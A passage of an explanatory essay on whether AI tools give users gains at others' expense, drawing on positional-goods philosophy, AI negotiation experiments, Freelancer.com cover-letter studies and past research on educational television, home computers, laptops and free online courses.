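In this model Callum can lose at most 25 in a single contest, because that is all he has at stake. But people compete for grades, jobs and homes, and the absolute gain from one assistant may have to make up for losses in all of them.

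### Taking the better tool away

If Ines's assistant leaves Callum 13.9 worse off, one remedy is to take it away from her. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many see it as a problem for egalitarians because it usually harms some people without helping anyone. Brighouse and Swift argue that positional goods are an exception. If fewer people earned doctorates, people with master's degrees would know no more than before, but they would have better chances in the job market. Even someone who only wants to help the worst off, and doesn't value equality in itself, would then have a reason to level down. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, calls this the convergence thesis because it leads people with rival theories of justice to similar conclusions.

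In *More on Positional Goods* (2004), a posted summary of his paper with Swift, Brighouse concedes that an unequal distribution can leave some people worse off in one respect but better off overall.

Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, disputes an earlier step in the argument. Freiman argues that education is not truly positional as a means to a job, because more education for some can improve the job prospects of people who stay lower in the ranking. Suppose Donna, who has a doctorate, beats Mary, who has a master's degree, to a post at a research institute. Donna cures cancer there, wins new funding, and hires Mary for a better job than the one Mary lost. Mary still ranks below Donna, but her degree is now worth more to her. The supply of apples, like the supply of jobs, is fixed at any given moment, and a rich shopper can outbid a poor one for them, but apples aren't considered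 positional because farmers can grow more.

Freiman grants that education might still be positional in practice if growth came too slowly to help Mary. To suggest that growth would come soon enough, he uses an estimate that each year of schooling adds 0.58 percentage points to economic growth. Cutting everyone's education by a year would then cost a worker who starts on $20,000 nearly $400,000 over a 50-year career. That assumes the worker's pay rises in step with the economy, which poorly paid workers can't count on. Freiman's arguments do shift the burden of proof, as he intends, but they are more persuasive over decades than for someone applying this year. Cass adds that a shortage of good jobs may last for the foreseeable future.

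The growth argument applies fairly well to AI. A researcher with a frontier model might start the firm that later employs Callum. But growth doesn't help him when they compete for a prize of fixed size, and Freiman himself accepts that political power and starting positions in a race are positional.

Tyssedal's objection doesn't depend on growth. Imagine ten people and three attractive jobs, which go to the three people with the most education. If a government narrows the educational gaps without changing the ranking, the same three people get the jobs. If it makes everyone's education equal, employers have to choose some other way, and there are still only three jobs. Nobody can know in advance whether the new method will favour the people who previously missed out.

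This is right about the number of winners, but it depends on the top three always winning. In the worked contest, the better-equipped person is only more likely to win, so the size of the gap matters. Taking away Ines's assistant raises Callum's chance from 33% to 50%. Most real selection is similarly uncertain, because judges, juries and interviewers disagree with one another. Levelling down can therefore help particular people in a fixed contest, though Ines's chance falls by as much as Callum's rises.

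A more practical difficulty is that people find new ways to compete. Freiman argues that if everyone had the same credentials, employers and applicants would turn to different ones, and the new contest might produce fewer useful skills. In *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, Freiman also argues against capping what parents spend on schooling, because rich families would then favour their children in ways that do less for poorer children. If Ines's AI subscription were banned, her parents could hire a human tutor, which would cost more and be harder for Callum to match.

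Cass says a government can instead increase the supply of the prize or weaken the link between rank and reward, for example by stopping employers from favouring qualifications that a job doesn't need. A school that grades pupils on a supervised exam weakens the link between a better assistant and a better mark. Neither approach works for what Cass calls position-defined goods, such as first place in a race, because they consist only of being ahead of others.

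The worked contest also offers a reason to give Callum the better assistant instead of taking it from Ines. Each of them nets 25 from the contest either way, but if both have the assistant, they also keep its absolute gains. Taking it from Ines would be better only where those gains are smaller than the cost of the tool.

### Three tests for a use of AI

Hirsch asked whether the prize is in fixed supply, and the answer can depend on the period. A university may admit the same number of students this year whatever applicants do, and more in ten years, but the top tenth of a class will still hold only a tenth of its students.

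One person's gain from AI can reduce another's without being positional, as often happens in ordinary competition. A translator who uses AI to work faster may take clients from another translator, but the clients get cheaper translations, and the number of jobs can grow.

Whether the gain from AI vanishes when everyone has it can depend on what the contest produces. Corchón distinguishes contests that produce nothing useful, such as a fight over a monopoly, from contests that produce something useful, such as research. A government that cares about welfare would stop many unproductive contests and might subsidise research. If two laboratories race to patent a drug and both adopt AI, neither improves its odds, but patients get the drug sooner.

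| Use of AI | Fixed prize? | Lowers someone else's gain? | Vanishes when all have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a chemistry lesson | No | No | No |
| Polishing a statement for a limited number of university places | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Racing a rival laboratory to a patent | Yes | Yes | For the laboratories, but not for patients |
| Translating faster for paying clients | No | Often | Partly, since clients keep the lower prices |

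When all three answers are yes, people without the tool lose, and giving it to everyone only returns them to where they started, minus its cost. When people would still benefit if everyone used the tool, wider access is worth having even if some users stay ahead. Many uses are mixed. When Ines revises for an exam with AI, she learns some chemistry and also moves up the ranking, so the outcome depends on how large each effect is.

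The third test is hard to run because a simple experiment can't separate a relative gain from an absolute one. Suppose a researcher gave the assistant to Ines by lottery and compared her result with Callum's. The difference would be 33.3, although Ines gained only 19.4 and the rest was Callum's loss. If both had received the assistant, neither would have gained anything from the contest. To separate the two kinds of gain, researchers have to vary how many competitors have the assistant, for instance by giving it to one side of a negotiation in some trials and to both sides in others.

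## Where does better AI win at someone else's expense?

Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $70. A deal is worth $30 to the two of them together, which economists call the joint surplus, and the price only affects how they split it. At $60, the seller is $20 better off and the buyer $10. A better negotiator can move the price in their own favor, which takes money from the other side. They can also find a buyer the seller would never have met, which creates a surplus.

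Several research groups have had AI agents bargain with each other while controlling which model each side used. Their results help separate gains that come at someone else's expense from gains that don't. Hiring is harder to classify because employers also learn about applicants from their applications, and AI changes how much they learn.

### An office market with two grades of agent

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in second-hand goods that Anthropic ran in December 2025 with 69 employees recruited at its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals on Slack, and no human could step in once trading had begun.

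Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Participants rated the results of all four copies before they learned which one counted or how the copies differed. The one that counted was an all-Opus copy, in which the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants then exchanged the real goods.

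Opus agents got better prices than Haiku agents. Anthropic compared prices for the same item across different copies of the market, using the 161 items that sold at least twice. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price, $12, and an eighth of the average price, $20.05. In one case, a seller sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus.

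These price effects are transfers, and they almost cancel out when both sides upgrade. If the two effects don't influence each other, adding the estimates gives the following prices.

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Price compared with two Haiku agents |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | Same |
| Opus | Haiku | $2.68 higher |
| Haiku | Opus | $2.45 lower |
| Opus | Opus | $0.23 higher |

Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers but $18.63 from Opus buyers. Those averages cover different items, and with the item held fixed, having a Haiku buyer instead of an Opus buyer accounts for $2.45 of the $5.55 difference.

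Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, which is a large difference because participants in the real market averaged between five and six deals, counting both purchases and sales. These extra deals may have created new value, since both agents accepted them and both owners presumably preferred the trade to no trade. There is good reason to expect some such gains from agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) points out that phoning every business to ask about custom options would take a shopper too much time and effort, while two agents can discuss all the options with very little.

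But an Opus agent may also have won a sale that a Haiku agent would otherwise have made to the same buyer, who had only $100 to spend. If better agents mostly found new trades, a market full of them should produce more trades overall. The four markets produced 782 deals, with 186 in the real one and an average of about 199 in the other three. The comparison is rough because one of those three was all-Opus, like the real one, and the other two were mixed, but it gives no sign that Opus agents increased the total number of deals. They probably took some of their extra deals from Haiku users.

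The participants with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic worries that people with worse agents could lose out without realising it. That would make the gap last longer, since people who don't know they are overpaying have no reason to switch. Participants may also have failed to notice because the difference was small, such as a couple of dollars on a box of ping-pong balls.

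The participants were volunteers at Anthropic, which makes both models. They traded with colleagues and spent money the company had given them, so the market was friendly and the stakes were low. Participants were assigned a model at random, but the deals that went ahead were not a random sample. As Anthropic acknowledges, the price estimates are too high if Opus agents were better at spotting good opportunities. The experiment is good evidence that a better agent can get a better price, but weak evidence of how much that would be worth in a market for flats or insurance.

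### Upgrading when the other side upgrades too

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 business negotiations between AI agents. The agents used nine large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each negotiation, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high, at about 80 units, or low, at about 40. They bargain for up to ten rounds over how many units to trade and how much the buyer will pay in total. Choosing the right quantity raises their combined profit, and the payment determines how they split it.

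When each model bargained against a copy of itself, the strongest models captured 98.9% of the largest possible joint profit, the middle group 96.4% and the weakest group 91.0%. In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest models also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side, despite instructions to refuse such contracts, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Nearly all of these contracts came from two older models that don't reason through a problem before answering. The stronger models' gains count as absolute because they appear when both sides have the better model.

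Liang and Xu then paired two OpenAI models, the strong GPT-5.2 and the cheaper GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the joint profit.

| | Seller has GPT-5-mini | Seller has GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer has GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| Buyer has GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% |

If both sides start with GPT-5-mini and the buyer upgrades, its share rises from 41.9% to 52.3%. If the seller then upgrades too, the buyer's share falls to 37.9%, lower than before either upgraded. Going back to the cheaper model would reduce it further, to 35.2%. Mixed pairs captured 96.8% of the possible joint profit and matched pairs 96.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Ines and Callum faced the same trap in the worked contest, where each was better off buying the assistant whatever the other did.

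The value of a better model depends on the starting point. Moving from an outdated model to a decent one mostly prevents mistakes, which helps everyone involved. Moving from a decent model to a top one adds a little joint profit (2.5 percentage points between the middle group and the strongest) and a good deal of bargaining power. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2. The stronger model earned more partly by holding out longer before agreeing.

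But a higher-ranked model isn't always a stronger bargainer when the two sides use models from different companies. In matches between the three companies' best models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67% of the joint profit as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller, though it was nearly as good as the others at finding the right quantity. Instructions mattered more than the company or the model. Liang and Xu told each agent how costly delay was to both sides, and in the pairings of the two OpenAI models, buyers averaged 67% when they were the more patient side and 26% when the seller was.

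Liang and Xu point out that a user can set an agent's patience for free. Someone with a cheaper model could therefore recover much of what the model loses by making it more patient, at least until the other side does the same. This would be harder in practice than in the experiment, which told each side how patient the other was. A real agent would have to convince its opponent that it was patient.

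People can also miss out on gains that AI offers by overriding its advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants in a trading game could get advice from an AI, have it coach them or let it act for them. The AI's proposals produced more joint surplus than people's own in every version of the game. But people who received advice or coaching often changed or ignored it and drifted back towards the trades they would have made alone. There is some suggestive evidence that those who let the AI act for them tended to do better. Everyone had the same model, so the shortfall came from how people used it.

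### What a weaker agent costs in larger purchases

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent had a budget. To measure the effect of a mismatch, the researchers took the negotiations that every pairing had completed and compared the prices with those agreed between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more. Sellers with a weaker agent received 7% to 14% less, about 9.5% on average. Their profit would fall by a larger percentage, because their costs stayed the same.

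The average price in these cases was about $1.4 million, so expensive houses dominate the percentages, and 2% of the average is about $28,000. The weak models, such as GPT-3.5, were one or two generations older than DeepSeek-R1, so someone whose model is six months behind would probably lose less. Because both sides bargained over a known retail price, the design counts every dollar as a transfer and cannot detect new value.

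Most people buy from businesses far more often than they sell to them, so they are usually on the side that loses less than the seller would from having a weak agent. The people most exposed would be those who sell for a living without a large firm behind them, such as freelance designers or second-hand car dealers. This gap may not hold in every kind of market, since in Anthropic's office market Haiku cost its users about as much when they bought as when they sold.

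Even a 2% loss gives richer people a stronger reason to pay for a better agent, because the fee is the same for everyone but the saving grows with the amount of money at stake. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is 2% of $12,000, so a household would come out ahead by subscribing only if it haggled over more than $12,000 of purchases a year. Firms negotiate over far more than households do, so they gain most from paying for the best agent.

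Zhu and colleagues also found one pattern that worked against well-off buyers. Agents with large budgets settled quickly once the price was within reach, while agents with small budgets kept negotiating and got discounts almost nine percentage points larger. Some agents revealed a large budget when the seller asked, and the seller raised its price to match, sometimes above retail. A rich user can avoid this by giving the agent a lower budget.

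Poor buyers can't so easily fix their own problem, which is that weak agents sometimes agreed to prices above their user's limit. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, did so in 11.8% of cases, against 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. This only happened to buyers whose budget was below the retail price. Several cheaper models broke the limit about as rarely as DeepSeek-R1 or less often, so buyers don't need the best model to avoid overspending.

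### The person who writes the instructions

In the office market, the choice of model mattered, but the user's instructions didn't seem to. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark the participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items sold for about $6 more, mainly because they had set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, aggressive instructions made no reliable difference to sellers, and buyers who gave them didn't pay less.

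Imas, Lee and Misra found nearly the opposite in *Agentic Interactions* (2026). Each participant wrote instructions for two agents, one to buy a used Toyota Camry and one to sell it. The buyer could otherwise get the car from a dealer for $22,000, and the seller could trade it in for $18,000, so every deal divided the same $4,000. Participants could rehearse as often as they liked, and their bonus rose with the surplus their agents won. For comparison, other participants haggled with each other directly. Because everybody had the same goal, differences in the results couldn't come from differences in taste.

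Results varied at least as much when AI agents negotiated for people as when people negotiated with each other, even though a shy person and a bold one had the same negotiator. Participants' personal traits, including gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about those traits. An embedding, which is a numerical encoding of text, explained about 63%. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to write effective instructions "machine fluency", which is one part of use skill, and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

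The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to, because their instructions were written differently. At Anthropic, Claude interviewed everyone and the company turned the answers into instructions, so nobody had to be good at writing them. In the car experiment, people wrote their own instructions, and good writers got more out of the same model. An assistant that asks its user sensible questions can apparently remove much of the advantage of machine fluency, leaving the difference between models. The car deal was also simple enough that a stronger model may have had little to add.

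*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents that entrants had designed. Agents with instructions that emphasised warmth did significantly better than cold ones, so someone who tells an agent to be ruthless may be wasting the advantage of a better model. Advice on how to instruct an agent is free to pass on, which makes it easier to share than a subscription.

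### When everyone can write a good cover letter

An employer reads a cover letter partly to guess how good the applicant is, and the letter helps only if better applicants write better ones. The economist Michael Spence showed in the 1970s that effort with no other use can reveal which candidates are better, if weaker ones find it harder.

Suppose Callum, a freelance programmer, applies for a job that pays $100. His only rival is a worse programmer. Callum can see at once how he would do the work, so writing a letter tailored to the job takes him $10 worth of time. His rival would have to puzzle over the job for hours, which would take $120 worth of time. Only Callum finds the letter worth writing, so an employer who hires whoever wrote one gets the better programmer, and Callum nets $90.

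Now AI writes a tailored letter for either of them in seconds. Both send one, so the employer can't tell who is the better programmer and picks at random. Callum's chance of getting the job falls from 100% to 50% and his average earnings from $90 to $50, while his rival's average earnings rise from nothing to $50. Callum loses because both of them have AI that is good enough, not because his rival has better AI. Together they save the $10 that Callum used to spend on writing, but half the time the employer gets the worse programmer.

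Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this idea on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They had an AI model score each proposal on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had understood the task, and used click records to estimate how long each applicant had spent on the application.

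Before ChatGPT, an application letter that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised an applicant's chance of being hired as much as lowering their bid by $26 did, when most bids were between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value better letters, because they came from applicants who had put in more effort and were more likely to finish the job. After AI tools spread, employers gave much less weight to the letters, and a good letter no longer predicted whether the hired worker would finish.

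The average job also drew more applications, rising from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards, and each application's chance of success fell by more than half. Hirsch described this kind of crowding. Galdin told Tuck School of Business that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

To estimate who loses, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before AI and then removed letters from it. Employers in the model hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, because applicants could compete only on price. Employers were about as well off as before, since they paid less for somewhat worse work, and the total surplus fell by only 1%. Most of the harm was therefore a transfer from abler workers to weaker ones. These figures describe the extreme case, in which letters carry no information.

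The ablest workers lost so much because employers had little besides the letters to judge them by. Ratings and other visible facts about a worker explained only about 3% of the variation in ability that the letters had revealed. Employers can't use ratings to tell a brilliant programmer from a poor one when neither has reviews.

### Who gains when letters stop working

Freelancer.com provided an unusually clean test of a paid tier in April 2023, when it launched a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter in one click. Only workers on plans costing $8.95 a month or more could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) compared workers with and without access before and after the launch, using more than five million cover letters.

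AI access made cover letters more tailored, by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and the workers who had written the least tailored letters improved most. It also raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by 5.2%. The callback estimate is fragile, and Cui and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

Even so, it shows why the second test matters. Cui and colleagues found no change in total interviewing or hiring, and workers with access sent about 85% of all applications. If the number of callbacks was fixed and both groups began with the same chance of getting one, a 5.2% lead for workers with the tool means they gained less than 1% each, while those without it lost about 4%. Almost all of the measured benefit would then come from the loss to workers without the tool. This arithmetic is only an illustration, but whenever nearly everyone has a tool, the few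 without it bear most of the loss.

After the launch, the correlation between a well-tailored cover letter and a callback fell by 52%. It fell for letters written without the tool as well as those written with it, so employers gave less weight to a careful letter even when the applicant had spent half an hour writing it.

Employers turned instead to reputation scores, which summarise a worker's past jobs on the site and are much harder to fake. The link between reputation and callbacks grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues note that this could favour established workers over newcomers. This is the hiring finding most relevant to entrenchment, because people can only build a reputation if somebody hires them first. If employers elsewhere do the same, they may lean more on degrees, famous former employers and personal recommendations. Ines's university place would then help her more, even if Callum's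 cover letter were as good as hers.

Results from other settings are mixed. *Labor market signals*, based on two field experiments, also found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most, but didn't get them more interviews. The improvement was in the standard passages that recruiters hardly consider. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they put more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

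Cui and colleagues recount that Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton studied an earlier tool, which mainly corrected spelling and grammar, on a similar website. It helped jobseekers get work, and the employers who hired them were no less satisfied. This result was better than the one for generated letters, probably because correcting someone's spelling keeps their own description of their experience and makes it easier to read, while a generated letter replaces the evidence that an employer was looking for.

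In the podcast interview *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can blur or sharpen the differences between job applicants, depending on who benefits most. If weak candidates improve most, their applications catch up with the strong ones and employers learn less from them. If strong candidates are also better at using AI, the gap widens and employers learn more. On Freelancer.com, weak applications caught up and employers learned less, though the site's AI tool needed only one click. Workers who spent longer editing their AI drafts were more likely to get an offer, a possible sign that editing could start to reveal skill again.

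### Uses that take nothing from anyone

Many uses of AI involve no competition. A patient who uses an assistant to translate a hospital letter or learn what her diagnosis means doesn't understand it any less when her neighbour does the same with a better model.

Competition often begins at the next step. Once she understands the diagnosis, she may want an earlier appointment with a specialist. An agent that checks the clinic's website every minute for cancellations would help her only by getting the slot before other patients. If every patient had such an agent, the same number of people would get early appointments, and the clinic's website would be busier.

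Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, hope that agents will give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. Agents that compare prices or manage subscriptions, two of the tasks the paper lists, mostly save people time. When agents negotiate terms or challenge unfair charges, which are also on the list, they face an opponent, as they would in complaints and lawsuits, and the benefit depends on how well equipped that opponent is.

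| Use of AI | Fixed prize? | Lowers someone else's gain? | Vanishes when all have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haggling over the price of one item | Yes | Yes | Almost entirely |
| Finding a trade that nobody would otherwise have made | No | No | No |
| Avoiding a contract that loses money | No | Only if the other side would have profited from the mistake | No |
| Generating a cover letter | Yes, for a given number of jobs | Yes | Yes, and employers learn less than before |
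| Correcting the spelling in a résumé | Yes, for a given number of jobs | Yes | Partly, since employers can still read applications more easily |
| Watching for a cancelled appointment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Translating a letter or understanding a diagnosis | No | No | No |

The evidence is strongest for the first and third rows, where researchers varied the model on each side. The evidence for the fourth row comes from one website, and the evidence for the spelling row comes from a single experiment. The second row is plausible, but the extra deals in Anthropic's market don't establish it.

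A gain at someone else's expense can go to the less privileged party. If Callum's agent gets $300 off his rent, the money comes from his landlord. An egalitarian would welcome that transfer but worry about one in the other direction. Who gains depends on who has the better agent. At present that is more likely to be the landlord, who can spread the cost of a good agent across many tenants.

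## Did earlier technologies narrow gaps in education?

The gap between richer and poorer children will grow if richer children learn more from AI assistants, even though one child's learning takes nothing away from another's. Earlier technologies raised the same worry, and researchers have studied what happened when poorer children got educational television, home computers, school laptops, free university courses and adaptive teaching software. In several cases a lottery, an income limit or the position of a television tower decided who got the technology, so researchers could compare similar children with and without it.

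### The knowledge gap hypothesis

The pessimistic prediction predates the home computer. In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed that when the media cover a topic more heavily, better-educated people learn about it faster, so the knowledge gap grows even though everyone may learn something. They suggested that educated people read more easily, already know something about most subjects, have more acquaintances who discuss the news, and choose to read more of it. They also thought newspapers wrote mainly for educated readers and tended to drop a story before everybody else had heard it.

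"Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge" (1970) used four kinds of evidence to test the idea that news coverage widens gaps in knowledge between more and less educated people. Studies of two big news stories in 1964, one of them Khrushchev's resignation, found that the gap in awareness between these groups widened over two days. Polls showed a similar pattern between 1949 and 1965. The share of college-educated Americans who expected people to reach the Moon rose from under 20% to over 80%, while the share among those with only a grade-school education reached 38%.

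A newspaper strike in 1959 allowed a test of the reverse prediction, that the gap should shrink when people lose their newspaper. After a week without a paper, college-educated people in the strike town scored 0.44 points higher than high-school graduates on an eleven-question quiz about current events. In a nearby town that still had its paper, the difference was 1.08 points. The gap was smaller in the strike town mainly because its college-educated residents scored 0.95 points lower than those in the other town, while its high-school graduates scored only 0.31 points lower.

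Interviewers asked 600 people in Minneapolis and St Paul to read two science articles each and say what they remembered. Schooling predicted understanding more strongly for topics that had often appeared on local front pages.

None of these tests is strong. The two towns differed in size and wealth before the strike, the Moon polls measured belief and their wording changed, and some of the differences in the article experiment could easily be due to chance. But later research supports the central claim. *What we do and don't know* (Lind and Boomgaarden, 2019) pooled studies published between 1966 and 2018 and found that more media information was associated with wider knowledge gaps between people with more and less education. Print and especially online media widened the gaps, while television left them about the same.

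Less educated people may know less about current events because they see less news or because they learn less from what they see. *Tracing Knowledge Gaps* (Wirz, de León and colleagues, 2025) tested both explanations by combining surveys with records of what 874 people in Switzerland and Germany read online at the start of the Covid pandemic. Less educated people read less news about the virus and knew less about its origin, but they learned more than educated people did from the Covid news they read. The difference in how much people read therefore better explains the gap.

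A gap in knowledge of a single fact closes once everybody has heard it. Tichenor and colleagues thought the 1969 Moon landing had probably closed the gap in belief that people could reach the Moon. Skills such as reading have a higher ceiling, and a child who reads well at six can use that skill to learn other things. Tichenor and colleagues also suspected that television might be a "knowledge leveler", because its use depended less on education. The children's programme *Sesame Street*, which began in November 1969, provided a good test of this idea.

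### Television that reached poor homes

Sesame Street's creators wanted to prepare poor children for school. The programme cost about $5 per child per year in 2016 dollars, but about a third of American households couldn't receive it at first. It mostly aired on public stations, many of which used ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channels. Those signals faded faster with distance, and only 54% of households with a television had a set that could pick them up.

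Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*, used this accident to measure the programme's effect. They estimated each county's reception from technical factors such as the distance to the tower and the type of channel, so that richer families' better television sets would not distort the comparison. In counties with good and poor reception, they compared children who were under school age in 1969 with children who had already started school. They used the 1980 census to check who was in the right grade for their age.

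Moving from a typical poor-reception county to a typical good-reception one raised the share of children in the right grade by 3.2 percentage points. About 20% of the sample were behind, so the programme cut that share by roughly a sixth. The gain was larger in poorer places, at about 5.8 points in a county where two-thirds of people had not finished high school. On the same fitted line, the gain was about zero in a county where only a quarter had not finished.

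The extra gain in poorer counties is less certain than the average gain. Kearney and Levine's data were too limited to separate the extra gain from the effects of other changes for young children in those counties at the time. The abstract of the published version, *Early Childhood Education by Television*, singles out boys and doesn't mention poorer areas.

A small experiment supports the finding that poor children learned from Sesame Street. In 1971 the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, gave some low-income families in Winston-Salem and Los Angeles, chosen by lottery, the cable service or converter they needed to watch. Their children gained 0.36 standard deviations more on a vocabulary test than the other children. The researchers also urged those families to watch, so part of the gain may have come from parents taking more interest in letters and numbers.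 Mares and Pan (2013) reviewed studies from 15 countries and found significant effects in both rich and poor countries.

Whether *Sesame Street* narrowed the gap between rich and poor children was controversial from the start. In *Sesame Street Revisited*, Cook, Appleton and colleagues reanalysed the testing organisation's data and concluded that the programme was probably widening the gap. As Buckingham recounts in *Measuring and debating effectiveness*, they reasoned that children learned little unless somebody encouraged them to watch, and that middle-class parents were more likely to do so. Cook and colleagues also argued more generally that a programme open to everyone cannot narrow a gap unless poorer children use it more or get more help with it.

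Other evidence weakens the claim about viewing. Surveys in poor neighbourhoods during the 1970s found that more than 90% of the audience had seen the programme and that two-thirds to three-quarters watched regularly, except in some areas where only a UHF station carried it. The makers had spent heavily on publicity there. The general argument also overlooks what the programme taught. A child who already knows the alphabet gains little from another lesson on it, so a child who knew less can gain more from the same amount of viewing.

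The findings are easier to reconcile given that Kearney and Levine measured whether children were in the right grade. Most children were, without any help, so a richer child who learned a good deal from Sesame Street would not show up as a gain. Kearney and Levine therefore have fairly good evidence that fewer children fell behind, but not that poorer children caught up in everything the programme taught. Joan Cooney, one of the programme's founders, said in 1998 that it had raised both poor and middle-class children but hadn't closed the gap, because everyone was running faster.

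The advantage also seems to have faded. Kearney and Levine found no effect on high-school graduation or college attendance, and no clear effect on test scores at the end of high school. Adult wages may have risen by just under 1%, about what the early gains would predict but too little to measure reliably. Kearney and Levine suggest that a single boost before school does not last unless something later builds on it.

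### Computers without lessons

Home computers, which leave children to choose what they learn, have had much worse educational results than Sesame Street, whose producers chose the lessons.

Romania gave low-income families vouchers to buy a home computer. In *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital*, Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2010) compared families just under the income limit with those just over it, who were nearly as poor but got no voucher. The voucher raised computer ownership by more than 50 percentage points, according to *Home Computers and Human Capital*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Children in families with a voucher did better on tests of computer skills and on reasoning puzzles, but got lower grades in maths, English and Romanian. Because only poor families could get the voucher, the programme probably widened the gap in grades between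 poor and rich children, although it narrowed the gap in computer skills.

According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty, few of these children used the computer for homework, and most played games. The harm appeared smaller where parents had rules about homework and computer use. Parents who set such rules may differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive, but Malamud (2019) sensibly concludes that parents' supervision matters when children would not choose useful activities themselves.

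Vigdor, Ladd and Martinez (2014), in *Scaling the Digital Divide*, used school records from North Carolina, where poorer children were less likely to have a computer and those who had one used it differently. The study compared the same pupils before and after they got a home computer, and compared areas that got high-speed internet at different times. Maths and reading scores fell modestly and stayed lower. The researchers concluded that giving every pupil a computer and fast internet would widen the gaps in test scores. However, families choose when to buy a computer, and a purchase may coincide with other changes at home.

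In *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement*, Fairlie and Robinson (2013) studied 1,123 pupils in grades 6 to 10 at 15 California schools and gave free computers to a random group of them. Computer ownership and use rose substantially, but grades, test scores, credits, attendance and discipline did not change. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest gains or losses. This is probably because the pupils spent no more time on homework than before.

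J-PAL suggests that the results in Romania and California may differ because a home computer was more unusual for a child in Romania, and so perhaps more distracting. The California results cover only a short period, so they can't rule out a benefit that takes years to appear.

A longer test comes from Peru, which gave laptops to rural primary schools through One Laptop per Child, a campaign to supply cheap laptops to children in poor countries. The first evaluation, *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2017), covered 318 schools after 15 months. Computers per pupil had risen from 0.12 to 1.18 in the schools that got the laptops. Children there used computers much more, at school and at home, but did no better in maths or language. *Laptops in the long run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 531 schools and ten years. It found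 no significant gains in academic performance, in completion of primary or secondary school, or in university enrolment, and some evidence that pupils in the laptop schools moved up through the grades more slowly.

The children became better at using computers. Their teachers had some training but rarely used the laptops in class. This is the clearest case of a poor population getting full access for years without any academic benefit, but it is less informative about a city school with trained teachers and reliable internet.

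### Free courses and who takes them

Devices without lessons didn't help, but free lessons don't guarantee that poorer students will use them. Around 2012, universities began offering massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone could take for free. Many people hoped they would bring elite teaching to people who couldn't afford it.

Hansen and Reich (2015), in *Democratizing education?*, compared the neighbourhoods of American participants in 68 such courses, run by Harvard and MIT between 2012 and 2014, with those of the whole population. Each extra $20,000 in a neighbourhood's median income raised the likelihood of taking part by 27%, according to Higher Ed Dive, an education news site. Each extra year of average schooling raised it by 69%.

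Background also affected who finished. Science Codex's *Even for free online education, socioeconomic disparities remain* reports that the odds of earning a certificate were about 1.75 times as high for a teenager with a graduate parent as for a similar teenager on the same course without a graduate parent. If 5% of teenagers without a graduate parent earned a certificate, about 8.4% of similar teenagers with one would. The gaps in participation and completion were both larger among adolescents and young adults than among older people, and a course is most likely to change someone's career at these younger ages.

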